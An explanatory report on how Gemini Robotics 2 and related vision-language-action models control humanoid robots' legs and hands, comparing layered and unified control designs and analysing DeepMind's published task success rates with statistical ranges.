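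The robot can also lean on the table. The H1-2 could reach about 80 cm from its ankles when standing unaided, and about 130 cm with one forearm on the table. Its centre of mass moved outside the area of its feet, but the table carried part of the load, with a force of about 120 newtons on the forearm. The simple support-polygon rule does not cover this case because it assumes that all contacts are on a flat floor. Bracing can still fail. In 4 of 15 attempts at maximum reach, the robot slowly fell forward until an emergency stop. Bracing also takes up an arm that the robot might need for the task.

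Shelves also make objects harder to reach. To reach a high shelf, the robot straightens its legs and raises its arms, so it can rise little further by extending its knees. At a low shelf, it has to lower its shoulders, keep its head clear and reach in from the front, because the board above stops it from bending over the object. Peng and colleagues note that an object on a cluttered shelf may be visible from only one angle and easy to grasp from only a few directions, so the posture that gives the best view may not suit the grasp.

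Putting something down changes the balance again. When the robot in the worked example lets go of its 3 kg object, its centre of mass jumps back about 2 cm. A robot that has moved its hips back to compensate for a heavy load has to bring them forward as it lets go.

Reaching the floor requires the largest change of posture. The robot can bend at the waist, squat or kneel, and each shifts its weight differently. Crouching lowers the centre of mass, which leaves less time for corrections. An uncorrected imbalance doubles in about 0.16 seconds when the centre of mass is 0.5 m high, compared with 0.21 seconds at 0.9 m.

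In *HuMI* (2026), a humanoid kneels on its right knee, picks up a ring toy with its right hand and lifts it. It has to balance over a narrow area and place its hand accurately after a large body movement. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, but in none of 10 when the high-level model specified only where the hands should go. Many postures put a hand in the same place near the floor, and the robot can hold only some of them.

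Some tasks require a robot to work at several heights. In *Learning Holistic Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation with a Bipedal Mobile Manipulator* (2026), a two-legged robot squats to pick up a plush toy from the ground, stands up, takes a step while holding the toy and puts it on a shelf. A person guided the robot remotely, so the demonstration tests its physical control but not its ability to plan the task. A more conventional controller, which calculated the arm's joint angles from a target for the hand, made the robot sway back and forth near the limits of its reach.

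## How one model can coordinate legs and hands

DeepMind says a single model, Gemini Robotics 2, controls the whole body, but its July announcement does not explain what the model sends to the legs. Other teams have described their own designs in detail, and one team built on an earlier Gemini Robotics model.

### Three meanings of "one model"

According to The Next Web, DeepMind wants "one AI brain to run every robot". Here, "one model" means that the same checkpoint runs robots with different bodies, but this doesn't explain how the checkpoint moves a leg.

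"One model" can also mean direct joint control, in which a single network outputs a command for every joint, from the ankles to the fingers.

In layered control, one VLA still decides what the whole body should do, but a separate whole-body controller moves the joints. The VLA sends this controller targets, such as a walking speed or hip height.

A design can have features of both direct and layered control, and the two can look alike from the outside. Yang and colleagues work with OLI, a full-size humanoid from the Chinese company LimX Dynamics. Their model outputs a target for each of 31 joints, including those in the legs, and a separate controller then changes the targets where balance requires it. A network can therefore output a target for every joint without setting any joint's final command.

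News reports also use "one" more loosely. Fast Feed describes Gemini Robotics 2 as several AI models combined into a single system that includes the planner, and says two VLAs control the robot's full-body movement and its grippers or hands. This more likely refers to Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2, the two VLAs in the July release, than to one VLA for the body and another for the hands. Parada attributes control "from feet to fingertips" to the full-size VLA alone.

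### What DeepMind has disclosed

DeepMind's Parada writes that the same model controls full humanoids and other two-armed robots. This clearly supports the view that the robots share one set of weights, and it agrees with humanoid.guide's report that Apollo 2 and the Franka arms use a single checkpoint.

She is less specific about the legs. She writes that the VLA "converts vision and language input into motor control" and can control entire humanoids. Both statements would be true whether the model outputs an angle for each knee or outputs a walking speed while another program controls the knees.

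According to Google DeepMind's product page for the successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model dynamically balances the robot's centre of gravity so that the robot can step, squat and bend instead of reaching from a fixed position. SiliconANGLE reported in July that Gemini Robotics 2 can also adjust the centre of gravity to reduce the risk of falls.

If those descriptions are literal, the VLA does at least part of the balancing. Balancing includes choosing a posture, such as moving the hips back before a long reach, which a slow model can do in advance. It also includes recovering from a sudden wobble, which requires a correction within a fraction of a second. DeepMind's description would fit a VLA that only chooses the posture.

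According to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, DeepMind used a mix of teleoperation, video examples and simulation for training. The use of simulation doesn't establish whether Gemini Robotics 2 has a separate balance controller. Developers often train such controllers in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking, but simulated robots can also supply training examples for a VLA.

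In its model card for On-Device 2, Google DeepMind advises developers to layer the model over low-level controllers for balance, force control and planning movements that avoid collisions. On-Device 2 is a different model, and whole-body control is outside its scope, so the advice is only indirect evidence about Gemini Robotics 2.

DeepMind also omitted details from its accounts of earlier models. Kadam and Parsa note that the first Gemini Robotics had a large vision-language network in the cloud and an action decoder on the robot, but that DeepMind did not describe how it connected or trained the two. For Gemini Robotics 2, Parada refers readers to a technical report on safety and a developer blog about using the models on their own hardware. Neither her announcement nor the product page for 2.5 describes what the VLA sends to a humanoid's legs.

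### A layered design built on a Gemini model

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a Gemini Robotics model on a balancing humanoid. The team used Gemini Robotics On-Device, the small VLA from June 2025, to control a Unitree G1. Most of the team are at the University of California, Berkeley, and two members, Peng Xu and Jinyu Xie, are at Google DeepMind. Parada's announcement also lists both names among the contributors to Gemini Robotics 2. So at least some people who worked on Gemini Robotics 2 knew this kind of design well, although that doesn't show they used it there.

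The VLA receives an instruction, images from two cameras in the robot's head, and proprioception that includes the body's tilt and height. It outputs target angles for the joints of the arms and hands. For the lower body, it outputs a forward or backward speed, a sideways speed, and a direction to face, rather than angles for the hips, knees and ankles.

A whole-body controller turns both parts into commands for all the robot's joints. This system's controller was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers first used the method on humanoids to train programs in simulation to keep the robot balanced, follow a commanded speed and adapt to changes in terrain.

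Each action chunk from the VLA covers 1.6 seconds, and the model computes the next chunk only after the robot has carried out the previous one. With the robot's centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, an uncorrected imbalance would grow about 200-fold in that time, so the controller has to make all the balance corrections during each chunk.

To record training examples, a person wore a virtual-reality headset and a motion tracker on each ankle, and held two hand controllers. The equipment estimated the pose of the person's whole body, and the whole-body controller converted it into movements of the G1. The VLA later acted through the same whole-body controller, so it had learned from movements that controller could produce. The team recorded two hours of examples for each task.

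Chen and colleagues uploaded their examples to a fine-tuning service, which returned a model adapted to the G1. They never had access to the VLA's weights. In principle, other developers with access to the service could do the same with their own robots.

The model had three tasks. In box packing, the robot put an object in a box. In cup insertion, it steadied a cup carrier with one hand and inserted a bottle with the other. In plate handover, it picked up a plate, passed it from one hand to the other and put it down at a target.

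### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Human examples alone did not produce reliable results. The VLA learned from movements guided by a person, but then had to handle the effects of its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues also note that the same action chunk can have different results, depending on delays, contact with objects and how closely the controller follows its targets. The team therefore had the model practise on the real robot and controller.

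A person first chose the better attempt in each of 100 pairs of recordings, considering grasp quality, smoothness and safety as well as progress. The researchers then used these choices to train a separate model that scores an attempt moment by moment.

The robot then tried each task 100 times. For every chunk, the researchers found moments in other attempts when the camera view was similar and compared what happened next. They labelled the chunk positive if its score was in the top 30% of that group, and negative otherwise. A chunk's label could therefore differ from the outcome of the whole attempt, as when a good movement in a failed attempt was labelled positive.

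The team fine-tuned the original VLA again, using the human examples and all the labelled chunks. During later attempts, they always gave the model the positive label, which steered it towards the better movements. They ran this cycle twice.

| Task | Success after human examples only | Success after two rounds of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box packing | 93% | 100% |
| Cup insertion | 70% | 98% |
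| Plate handover | 53% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the initial 53% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the rise to 96%. In another version of the experiment, the team kept only the best 30% of whole attempts. This worked almost as well on the two easier tasks, but reached only about 84% on the plate handover, where most of the useful information was in failed attempts.

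The model also learned to turn a box with its fingers before grasping it, and to try again after failing to insert a bottle. Neither behavior was in the human examples.

The researchers trained and tested the model on the same five to ten fixed arrangements of objects for each task. A 96% success rate therefore shows that it mastered those arrangements, but is weaker evidence that it could handle a plate in an unfamiliar place.

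All three tasks took place at a table, so the results don't show how well the VLA could use its walking commands. The robot still had to balance the whole time, and small leg movements kept shifting its cameras and hands. The VLA learned to work despite that.

The choice of VLA mattered too. The researchers trained π0.5, a model with publicly available weights from the US company Physical Intelligence, using the same examples and practice procedure, and it did worse on every task. Their paper gives π0.5's final result on the plate handover as 30% in one passage and 46% in another, both far below 96%. π0.5 often continued a movement with an empty hand after a failed grasp. Both models used the same controller, which suggests that keeping the robot upright was not the main obstacle in these tasks.

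### The watering can under layered control

The watering-can errand illustrates how such a system could divide the work. The numbers below are invented, and Gemini Robotics 2 may work differently.

| Stage | Targets from the VLA | Work of the whole-body controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk to the table | Forward at 0.4 m per second, facing the table | Places each foot and moves the leg joints |
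| Grasp the can | Speed zero; angles for one arm and hand | Shifts the hips back as the arm stretches |
| Lift it | Higher arm position | Compensates for the weight of the can |
| Walk to the shelves | New direction and speed; arm held steady | Takes steps with the extra load |
| Reach the bottom shelf | Lower hips; arm forward | Bends the hips and knees without tipping |
| Release the can | Open hand | Readjusts as the load disappears |

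Suppose the table is 2 m away. At 0.4 m per second, the robot covers 0.64 m in a 1.6-second chunk, so it needs about three chunks to reach the table. In each chunk, the VLA only has to output a speed and direction, and the controller computes dozens of joint movements during every step.

The long chunks become a problem if the can slips from the robot's hand on the way to the shelves. If this happens just after a chunk begins, the robot could walk another 0.6 m with an empty hand before the VLA responds to a new image. The controller would not help, because it only follows the walking command and keeps the robot upright, which it can still do after the can falls.

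The commands that Chen and colleagues used let their VLA set a walking speed and direction but not a body height, so it could not command a crouch for the bottom shelf. Parada says that Gemini Robotics 2 can make a humanoid crouch. If it uses layers, its VLA must send more than walking speed, direction and arm angles.

### How other systems send movements to the legs

Liu and colleagues describe two kinds of layered VLA for humanoids. One separates the upper body from the lower body, as in the G1 system above. Chen and colleagues took that division from Ψ0, an open loco-manipulation model released in March 2026. The other kind specifies the whole body's movement at once, either as a series of poses or in a compressed code.

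In Liu and colleagues' own system, HuGE, the VLA outputs a compressed code of 64 numbers at each time step, plus one value for each hand that means open or closed. The 64 numbers together represent a whole-body movement, and individual numbers don't correspond to particular joints. SONIC, a whole-body controller from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses the code and the robot's current joint positions to produce the joint commands. The code can represent movements that a walking speed can't, such as a crouch with one arm forward.

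The code also lets a VLA learn from people. A video of someone picking up a bottle shows how the body moves but does not include a robot's joint readings. Liu and colleagues converted human movements into SONIC's code, used SONIC to carry them out on a simulated G1, and recorded the joint angles. These angles gave the VLA approximate proprioception for the videos. Training included about 1,670 hours of human recordings and simulated robot data, followed by about 420 hours of recordings from real humanoids.

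That eases the shortage of humanoid data that DeepMind faced with Gemini Robotics 1.5. But many of the human recordings focus on hand movements. One dataset contained only the paths of the head and wrists, so the researchers paired them with a fixed standing posture for the legs. Such examples can teach a robot to reach, but not to step or crouch.

HuGE's tests also suggest that the vision-language part of a VLA needs further training for the model to control a humanoid. In one simulated comparison, the researchers trained only the part of a model that outputs actions, and the model failed every attempt at all seven tasks. When they trained the whole model, it succeeded in 88% of attempts to open a door and 77% of attempts to pick up and place a box, but it still failed every attempt at a task called DoubleDesk.

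NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, divides the VLA itself into two parts. Kadam and Parsa explain that a slow vision-language network passes information to a faster action module, and that NVIDIA trained the two together. This differs from putting a VLA on top of a separately trained balance controller. A system can do both, as one version of HuGE does by combining a GR00T-style VLA with SONIC.

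| System | Robot | Output of the high-level model | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Unitree G1 | Arm and hand angles, walking speed, heading | Separate controller |
| Liu and colleagues | Unitree G1 | Code of 64 numbers, each hand open or closed | Separate controller |
| Yang and colleagues | LimX OLI | Targets for 31 joints | Separate controller |
| Parada | Apollo 2 | Not disclosed for the legs | Not disclosed |

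DeepMind was not the first to have a VLA command a humanoid's legs. Ψ0 came out four months before Gemini Robotics 2. Chen and colleagues also list GR00T N1 and Helix, a 2025 model from the US robot maker Figure, among the VLAs that brought this approach to whole-body control. They don't explain how much of the leg movement those two models controlled, so Ψ0 is the clearer precedent. Parada's sentence begins "For the first time, our model", so she claims a first only for DeepMind's own models.

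### The case for layers

Speed is the most obvious reason to use layers, because a small controller can react to every wobble while the large network is still computing. The developer can also improve either layer without retraining the other, unless the controller's behavior becomes too different from what the VLA was trained with.

Splitting control into layers also leaves the VLA less to learn. Yang and colleagues note that demonstrations mostly record poses and paths of movement, which a high-level model needs. Demonstrations contain much less information about the forces that keep a robot upright. A separate controller can learn about those forces from many falls in simulation, and developers can reuse it for many tasks.

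Commanding a walking speed instead of joint angles may also help a company use one checkpoint for many robots. "Walk forward at 0.4 m per second" means the same thing on a tall humanoid and a short one, while a list of knee angles does not. If each robot has its own controller, the VLA can give both the same command. This is an inference from how the commands work, and DeepMind has not given it as a reason for any choice in Gemini Robotics 2.

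### The case for more unified control

The commands between the layers can be too simple for the task. HuGE's VLA can only open or close each hand, which would not be enough to tie a knot with a 22-joint SharpaWave hand. HuMI found the same problem with the legs. Its kneeling humanoid never succeeded when the high-level model specified only hand positions.

A second drawback is that the robot may not move as the VLA commanded. Yang and colleagues found that commanded and actual joint angles differed by an average of 4.4 degrees on the OLI humanoid during mobile work, compared with 0.65 degrees on a stationary ALOHA robot. A 4.4-degree error in the shoulder alone would make a hand 0.6 m away miss its target by almost 5 cm, compared with 7 mm for a 0.65-degree error.

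The two robots differ in much more than balance, so the whole-body controller may not cause all of the difference in error. Some of the error is delay, since a joint takes time to reach a new angle. When the commanded angles were nearly constant, the average error fell to 2.9 degrees for the humanoid and 0.4 degrees for the other robot, but the humanoid's was still about seven times as large.

A unified model could in principle learn how bending a knee moves the hand and plan the two movements together. It would not have to predict how another program might change its commands. Developers would also not have to decide in advance which movements the VLA can command.

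A fully unified model is difficult because it would have to understand a spoken request and also correct the ankles many times a second. One possible compromise is GR00T N1's design, which trains a slow network and a fast module together. A unified model would also need examples of good balance. Teleoperation recordings are a poor source of these when a whole-body controller keeps the robot upright, because the person supplies only the intended pose.

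Some researchers keep the layers and train the upper one to account for how the lower one tends to behave. Chen and colleagues did this through practice on the real robot. Yang and colleagues trained their model, HWAM, to predict the position the body would actually reach as well as the command to send. The benefit of this prediction depended on the training method. On a task in which OLI moved around and handled a plush toy, adding it raised the success rate from 55% to 73%, but with a simpler training method it lowered the rate from 60% to 45.5%.

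The published evidence favors layered control, with detailed commands passing between the layers. Gemini Robotics 2 probably also has a fast controller below the VLA, given how slowly large models run and what DeepMind recommends for On-Device 2. The VLA's commands for the legs would have to cover crouching as well as walking. They could be joint angles, a body height or a compressed code like SONIC's, and Apptronik's Artemis software might carry them out. A list of the VLA's outputs for Apollo 2, like the one Chen and colleagues give for the G1, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

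## Tasks that need legs as well as hands

DeepMind's July demonstrations range from putting away a watering can to tying a knot, and many of them would have worked on a robot without legs. A task did not need whole-body control if Apollo 2's arms and hands could have done it while mounted on a table.

Whether a task needs legs often depends on where the objects are. Arms on a table can screw a bulb into a desk lamp but can't reach a ceiling light. Taking something from a shelf doesn't always require legs. With only upper-body control, Gemini Robotics 1.5 could already take a can from the top shelf of a rack within Apollo's reach.

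A wheeled robot whose torso lowers far enough could also carry a can from a table to a low shelf, so this test doesn't distinguish legged robots from wheeled ones. Hansen and Xu suggest that a humanoid may have the advantage on uneven terrain, but the tasks that DeepMind and reporters describe don't involve stairs or rough ground.

### The watering can

The watering-can errand is the clearest case of a task that bolted arms could not do. The accounts by Parada and The Next Web together give this sequence:

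1. Apollo 2 receives the instruction, which names the can, the green bin and the bottom shelf, but not the table where the can is.
2. It walks to the table.
3. It picks up the can.
4. It takes a few steps to the shelves, carrying the can.
5. It bends down.
6. It puts the can in the green bin.

Arms bolted in place could pick up the can if it were close enough, but Apollo 2 needs its legs to get to the shelves and probably also to lower its hands to the bottom one.

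The Next Web reports that Apollo 2 bends at the shelves, while Roth, in *Google DeepMind's new AI model can control a robot's entire body*, describes it bending over to pick up the can. It may do both. Bending at the shelves is better evidence of whole-body control, because the can is on a table, which is already at a convenient height for a standing robot.

### Shelves, floors and cluttered rooms

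Roth describes another video in which Apollo 2 finds specific items on a shelf and removes them. A photo in the article shows it taking a baseball glove. The robot has to match the item's name to an object it can see, reach in, grip it, and pull it out without knocking over whatever is next to it.

A robot bolted to a table beside the shelf could do all of this unless the shelf is too high, too low or too wide to reach from one position. Roth does not give the shelf's size or height, so the glove task is weaker evidence of a new ability than the watering can task.

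Picking something up from the floor much more clearly requires legs as well as hands, because the robot has to walk to the object, lower its body, grasp the object and stand up with the extra weight. DeepMind tested this separately from picking up from a table or shelf, and humanoid.guide reports that it was the least reliable of the three. Parada lists crouching among the model's abilities, but neither account specifies whether Apollo 2 squats, kneels or bends at the waist to reach the floor.

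Parada also writes that the model can let a humanoid clean up a cluttered room. The closest demonstration takes place in a garage. *Gemini Robotics 2*, an account of the videos by the software company MindStudio, describes the robot being asked to carry a scrubbing mitt and a spray bottle to a bin, pack the tools into their kit and put the kit away. Arms bolted in place could do this only if everything were already within reach.

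The garage request specifies the objects and where some of them go. Tidying a cluttered room could be much harder, because the robot might have to decide which things are out of place and step around them while carrying something.

Legged robots had also tidied rooms before. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes the company's four-legged robot, Spot, picking up shoes and soda cans in a home, in a project that began at a 2025 hackathon. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did the reasoning, so other software must have controlled Spot's legs. On Apollo 2, DeepMind's own VLA controlled the legs.

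### Tasks that depend on better hands

Tying a knot, sealing a ziplock bag and screwing in a bulb are difficult for robots, but a pair of SharpaWave hands fixed to a workbench could attempt all three without legs. Google DeepMind (2025) had already shown the first Gemini Robotics model, trained mainly on data from the legless ALOHA 2 robot, packing a snack into a Ziploc bag.

The model's advance in July was the ability to do such work with five-fingered hands. MindStudio explains that a light bulb is awkward to hold because it is round, so the fingers must touch it in the right places to keep their grip. Some members of DeepMind's team reportedly thought tying the trash bag was nearly impossible.

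Legs can actually make these tasks harder, because a standing robot's sway moves its hands.

The Franka Duo has no legs, so its demonstrations are all tasks that can be done without them. Parada's example is tight packing, in which the robot fits objects closely together with its two-fingered grippers. Most of the On-Device 2 tests also belong in this group, since Google DeepMind (2026) evaluated that model mainly on two-armed tasks done while standing.

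Tying a trash bag takes skilled fingers, but lifting it out of a bin on the floor and carrying it away takes legs. The DeepMind test that humanoid.guide describes covers only the tying. A robot using a dustpan can stand still to sweep crumbs off a table but has to lower its hands to sweep the floor. DeepMind grouped its dustpan test with the finger tasks, which suggests that the test was mainly of the hands.

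| Demonstration or test | Could bolted arms do it? | Main new requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf | No | Walking and bending |
| Picking up from the floor | No | Lowering the body and standing up again |
| Carrying items to a bin in the garage | Only if everything is within reach | Walking with an object |
| Taking a named item from a shelf | Depends on the shelf | Reach, if the shelf is high, low or wide |
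| Bagging trash | They could tie the bag but not carry it away | Fingers, then legs |
| Using a dustpan | On a table, but not on the floor | Both hands, and legs for the floor |
| Knot, ziplock bag, light bulb | Yes | Fingers |
| Tight packing with the Franka Duo | Yes | Precise gripping |

### How the planner makes longer tasks possible

Tidying a garage takes many separate actions. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, puts them in order and checks the results. A robot can do a long task without legs, however. Live Science's *Robots receive major intelligence boost thanks to Google DeepMind's thinking AI* describes how, in 2025, the two-armed ALOHA used the 1.5 models to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash according to San Francisco's rules.

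Suppose someone asks a robot to put a mitt and a spray bottle in a bin. ER 2 could split the request into two steps and call the VLA with the instruction for the mitt. While the robot moves, ER 2 processes live video from the robot's cameras and plans the next step. When it detects the mitt in the bin, it calls the VLA again for the bottle.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that ER 2 can identify the last step the robot completed correctly and continue from there. If the robot drops the bottle, it therefore does not have to start again with the mitt.

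Retries matter more as a task gets longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has ten steps and the VLA completes each one in 90% of attempts. Without retries, the robot finishes the task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If ER 2 detects every failure and the robot gets one more attempt at each failed step, it finishes 90% of the time. If ER 2 detects only half the failures, the robot finishes 57% of the time.

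This calculation assumes that the robot can still reach the object after a failure. A robot that can crouch may be able to pick up a bottle that has rolled off the table, so whole-body control also makes recovery possible in tasks that begin at a table.

Parada writes that ER 2 can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve "hundreds of decisions". SiliconANGLE's description of these as hundreds of steps probably overstates the length of the plan, because two hundred steps in five minutes would leave only 1.5 seconds for each, barely enough time to pick up a can. Many of the decisions may be checks on whether to continue, stop or try again.

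### How well ER 2 follows a task

Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could tell how far a robot had got through a task. For each frame of a video, the model chose one of five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and did better than earlier Gemini Robotics models and the competing models tested.

ER 2 still assigned the wrong level to more than four frames in ten. Some mistakes would matter little, such as assigning 40–60% when the task was 39% complete. But if ER 2 rates a half-finished task as nearly done, it may move on too soon.

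ER 2 did better at finding the moment when something happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It was 91.3% accurate, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. Hansen and Xu report that much larger models performed about as well but ran at a quarter of the speed.

A one-second timing error is harmless in some tasks and serious in others. If coffee fills a 250 ml cup in five seconds, stopping a second late spills 50 ml. A robot that starts walking a second too early might leave before its hand has closed around a watering can.

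ER 2 can also judge success and failure from continuous video, while earlier versions used still images. This should help it catch spills and slips that happen between images. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 was the most accurate of the models they compared, but they give the figures only in a chart.

They also found that ER 2 planned better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, whether a VLA or a human teleoperator controlled the movement. The result with a human operator is useful because a person makes fewer movement errors than a VLA, so a larger share of the failures comes from the planner.

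### Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo

In the garage demonstration, Apollo 2 shares the work with the Franka Duo. MindStudio describes one robot finishing its part and then calling on the other to pack the tools and close the kit. According to Roth, Apollo 2 gives the instruction and the Franka Duo puts the tools away.

This is a sensible way to divide the work. Apollo 2 can carry things across the garage, which bolted arms couldn't do. Bolted arms are enough for packing tools, so the Franka Duo can do that without having to balance.

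It is less clear how the robots divide the work. According to MindStudio, each robot runs its own copy of the same model, reasons separately and tells the other what it has finished. SiliconANGLE says ER 2 splits a chore among several robots, which could mean that one planner assigns all the work. Hansen and Xu write only that the robots communicate through "a shared semantic understanding", which could fit either arrangement.

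Parada says collaboration can finish a job faster and do work that a single robot could not. The garage video is weak evidence that it is faster, because robots save time mainly by working simultaneously, and in MindStudio's account the second robot waits for the first to finish. The Franka Duo did need a second robot, since it could not have fetched the objects by itself, but Apollo 2 could in principle have packed the tools too.

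### What the videos establish

Engadget's article *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that, according to Google, the video contains "real-time footage" of "fully autonomous" robots. If so, each robot completed its task at least once, at the speed shown and without remote control, which is good evidence that the model can coordinate walking, bending and grasping.

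A video of a success doesn't show how many attempts came before it, or whether the robot would succeed if someone moved the shelves or swapped the watering can for a bucket. MindStudio notes that the videos include some failed grasps followed by retries. These failures and retries make the footage more informative than a series of perfect runs, but they don't show how often a retry works.

Engadget reports that DeepMind specifically trained the model for every task in the video. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, says the model can also handle tasks it was not trained on. Both statements could be true, but the page does not name any new task that required legs, so the watering-can task is not evidence that Apollo 2 could walk into an unfamiliar home and tidy it.

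Parada acknowledges that the robots "have more to advance in movement speed". The Next Web also describes them as slow and says they pause before moves that a person would make without thinking. Hansen and Xu say ER 2 can direct a task without "stop-and-think" pauses, so some of the delay may come from the VLA or from the need to move carefully. Apollo 2's listed top speed is a human walking pace, which suggests that its motors aren't slowing it down.

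## How often the tasks succeed

In DeepMind's July tests, Apollo 2 picked up objects from a shelf in about three quarters of its attempts, but from the floor in fewer than half. These are two of the eleven success rates DeepMind published with Gemini Robotics 2. DeepMind has also released figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5, including a 96% success rate in car factories, but mostly for different tasks.

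### The July figures

All eleven July figures come from charts in DeepMind's own announcement. Both humanoid.guide and Utomo's (2026) article for the software company eesel, *Gemini Robotics 2: what DeepMind's own numbers show*, list them. DeepMind used the same checkpoint for every test.

| Robot and hands | Task | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
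| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
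| Franka Duo, Robotiq grippers | Packing varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, Robotiq grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Lellouche (2026), in *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics 2, une IA pour robot humanoïde*, repeats the 45.7% for the floor and the 44% for the trash bag, and The Next Web repeats three of the finger scores from Bloomberg and the Chosun Daily. All of these outlets used DeepMind's figures, so their agreement doesn't make the results more certain.

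The three pick-up tests are the best evidence on whole-body control because they used the same robot, hands and checkpoint, and the main difference DeepMind reports is where the object was. The low score for the floor test is consistent with the large change of posture needed to reach the floor. However, the published figures don't separate falls from missed grasps or dropped objects, and DeepMind may have used different objects in the three places.

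Having to balance on legs may not lower the success rate much when objects are at a convenient height. Apollo 2's success rates for picking up objects were 68.4% from a table and 76.3% from a shelf, close to the 74.2% for general pick and place on the Franka Duo, which has a fixed base. The comparison is loose because the Franka Duo also had to put the object down.

### Why the finger scores vary so much

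Apollo 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, using the same hands. Utomo suggests that unscrewing tolerates more error. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the thread with the socket and keep it aligned while turning the bulb. When the robot unscrews a bulb, the socket keeps the bulb aligned until it comes loose.

The five finger tasks have an average success rate of 48.8%, or 38% without the unscrewing task. Neither average is much use for estimating how often the robot could change a light bulb, which requires removing the old bulb (92%) and fitting the new one (36%). If the two steps were independent, the robot would complete both about 33% of the time (0.92 × 0.36).

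In a chart caption quoted by Utomo, DeepMind describes a "medium to high success rate" for whole-body and gripper tasks and calls work with several fingers "challenging". The Next Web reports that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, considers true dexterity a distant goal. Rao also said robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

The Franka Duo's higher scores don't show that more degrees of freedom led to worse results on fine work, as Utomo concludes, because the two robots did different tasks. The Franka Duo was tested on fitting a part into a hole, and Apollo 2 on sealing a ziplock bag, which bends as the robot handles it. At least one robot would have to try the other's task before Apollo 2's lower scores could be attributed to its fingers.

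### How many attempts the figures could represent

Neither humanoid.guide nor Utomo gives the number of attempts behind each percentage. The percentages offer some clues, because only certain fractions round to them.

A success rate of 76.3% requires at least 38 attempts, with 29 successes, and a rate of 45.7% requires at least 35, with 16 successes. The table result of 68.4% would fit 26 successes in 38 attempts, or 13 in 19. The finger scores are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if the robot tried each task 25 times.

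These counts are inferred from the percentages, which would be the same with twice as many attempts and successes. A percentage could also be an average over several smaller tests.

A small number of attempts leaves a lot of room for luck. A robot that would succeed 70% of the time in the long run might easily succeed in 29 of 38 attempts on a good day. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% range, calculated by a method that captures the long-run rate in about 95% of experiments. One standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, uses the formula:

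range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. For the shelf, p = 0.763 and n = 38 give 0.739 ± 0.131, or roughly 61% to 87%.

| Apollo 2's task | Inferred count | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up from a shelf | 29 of 38 | 61–87% |
| Pick up from a table | 26 of 38 | 53–81% |
| Pick up from the floor | 16 of 35 | 30–62% |
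| Unscrew a bulb | 23 of 25 | 75–98% |
| Tie a trash bag | 11 of 25 | 27–63% |
| Ziplock bag | 10 of 25 | 23–59% |
| Screw in a bulb | 9 of 25 | 20–55% |
| Dustpan | 8 of 25 | 17–52% |

On these counts, the shelf and table results differ by only three successes, so there is no good reason to think Apollo 2 is better at shelves. The difference between the shelf and the floor is much harder to attribute to chance. If those two tasks were equally difficult, a difference that large would appear in only about one in a hundred such experiments. For the table and the floor, the figure is about one in twenty, which is borderline.

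The ranking of the four hardest finger tasks is not very reliable, because the trash bag and dustpan tasks differ by only three successes. The difference in success between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is far too large to be due to chance.

The ranges only account for chance variation between repeats of the same test, not for a different room, new lighting or an object the robot has never handled. Wired, as relayed by Slashdot, reports that AI models can't yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. An owner whose floor, shelves and objects differ from DeepMind's could see a lower success rate.

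### Picking up five things from the floor

Tidying a room usually means picking up several objects. Suppose there are five on the floor, that each attempt has the July success rate, and that the result of one attempt does not affect the next. The chance of picking up all five without a failure is:

0.457⁵ ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

If the robot may try each object a second time, the probability that both attempts fail is 0.543², or about 0.29. It therefore succeeds with each object about 71% of the time, and with all five about 17% of the time (0.705⁵).

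The same calculation for five objects on a shelf gives a 26% chance of success without retries and 75% with one retry per object. To clear five objects from the floor nine times out of ten without retries, the robot would need a success rate of about 98% per object.

Because the July figure is uncertain, these results are too. The robot would pick up all five objects on the first try only 0.2% of the time if the true rate were 30%, and 9% of the time if it were 62%.

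Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Apollo 2 might pick up a soft toy almost every time and a flat book almost never, and still average 45.7%. It would then clear a floor of soft toys quite reliably, but a second attempt at a book would probably fail for the same reason as the first. A fall could also end the whole job, even if the robot had retries left.

### Errors by the planner

The pick-up figures are for single actions, but in a longer job the planner can also fail. Utomo reproduces DeepMind's scores for how well ER 2 and its predecessor, ER 1.6, directed whatever carried out the movements.

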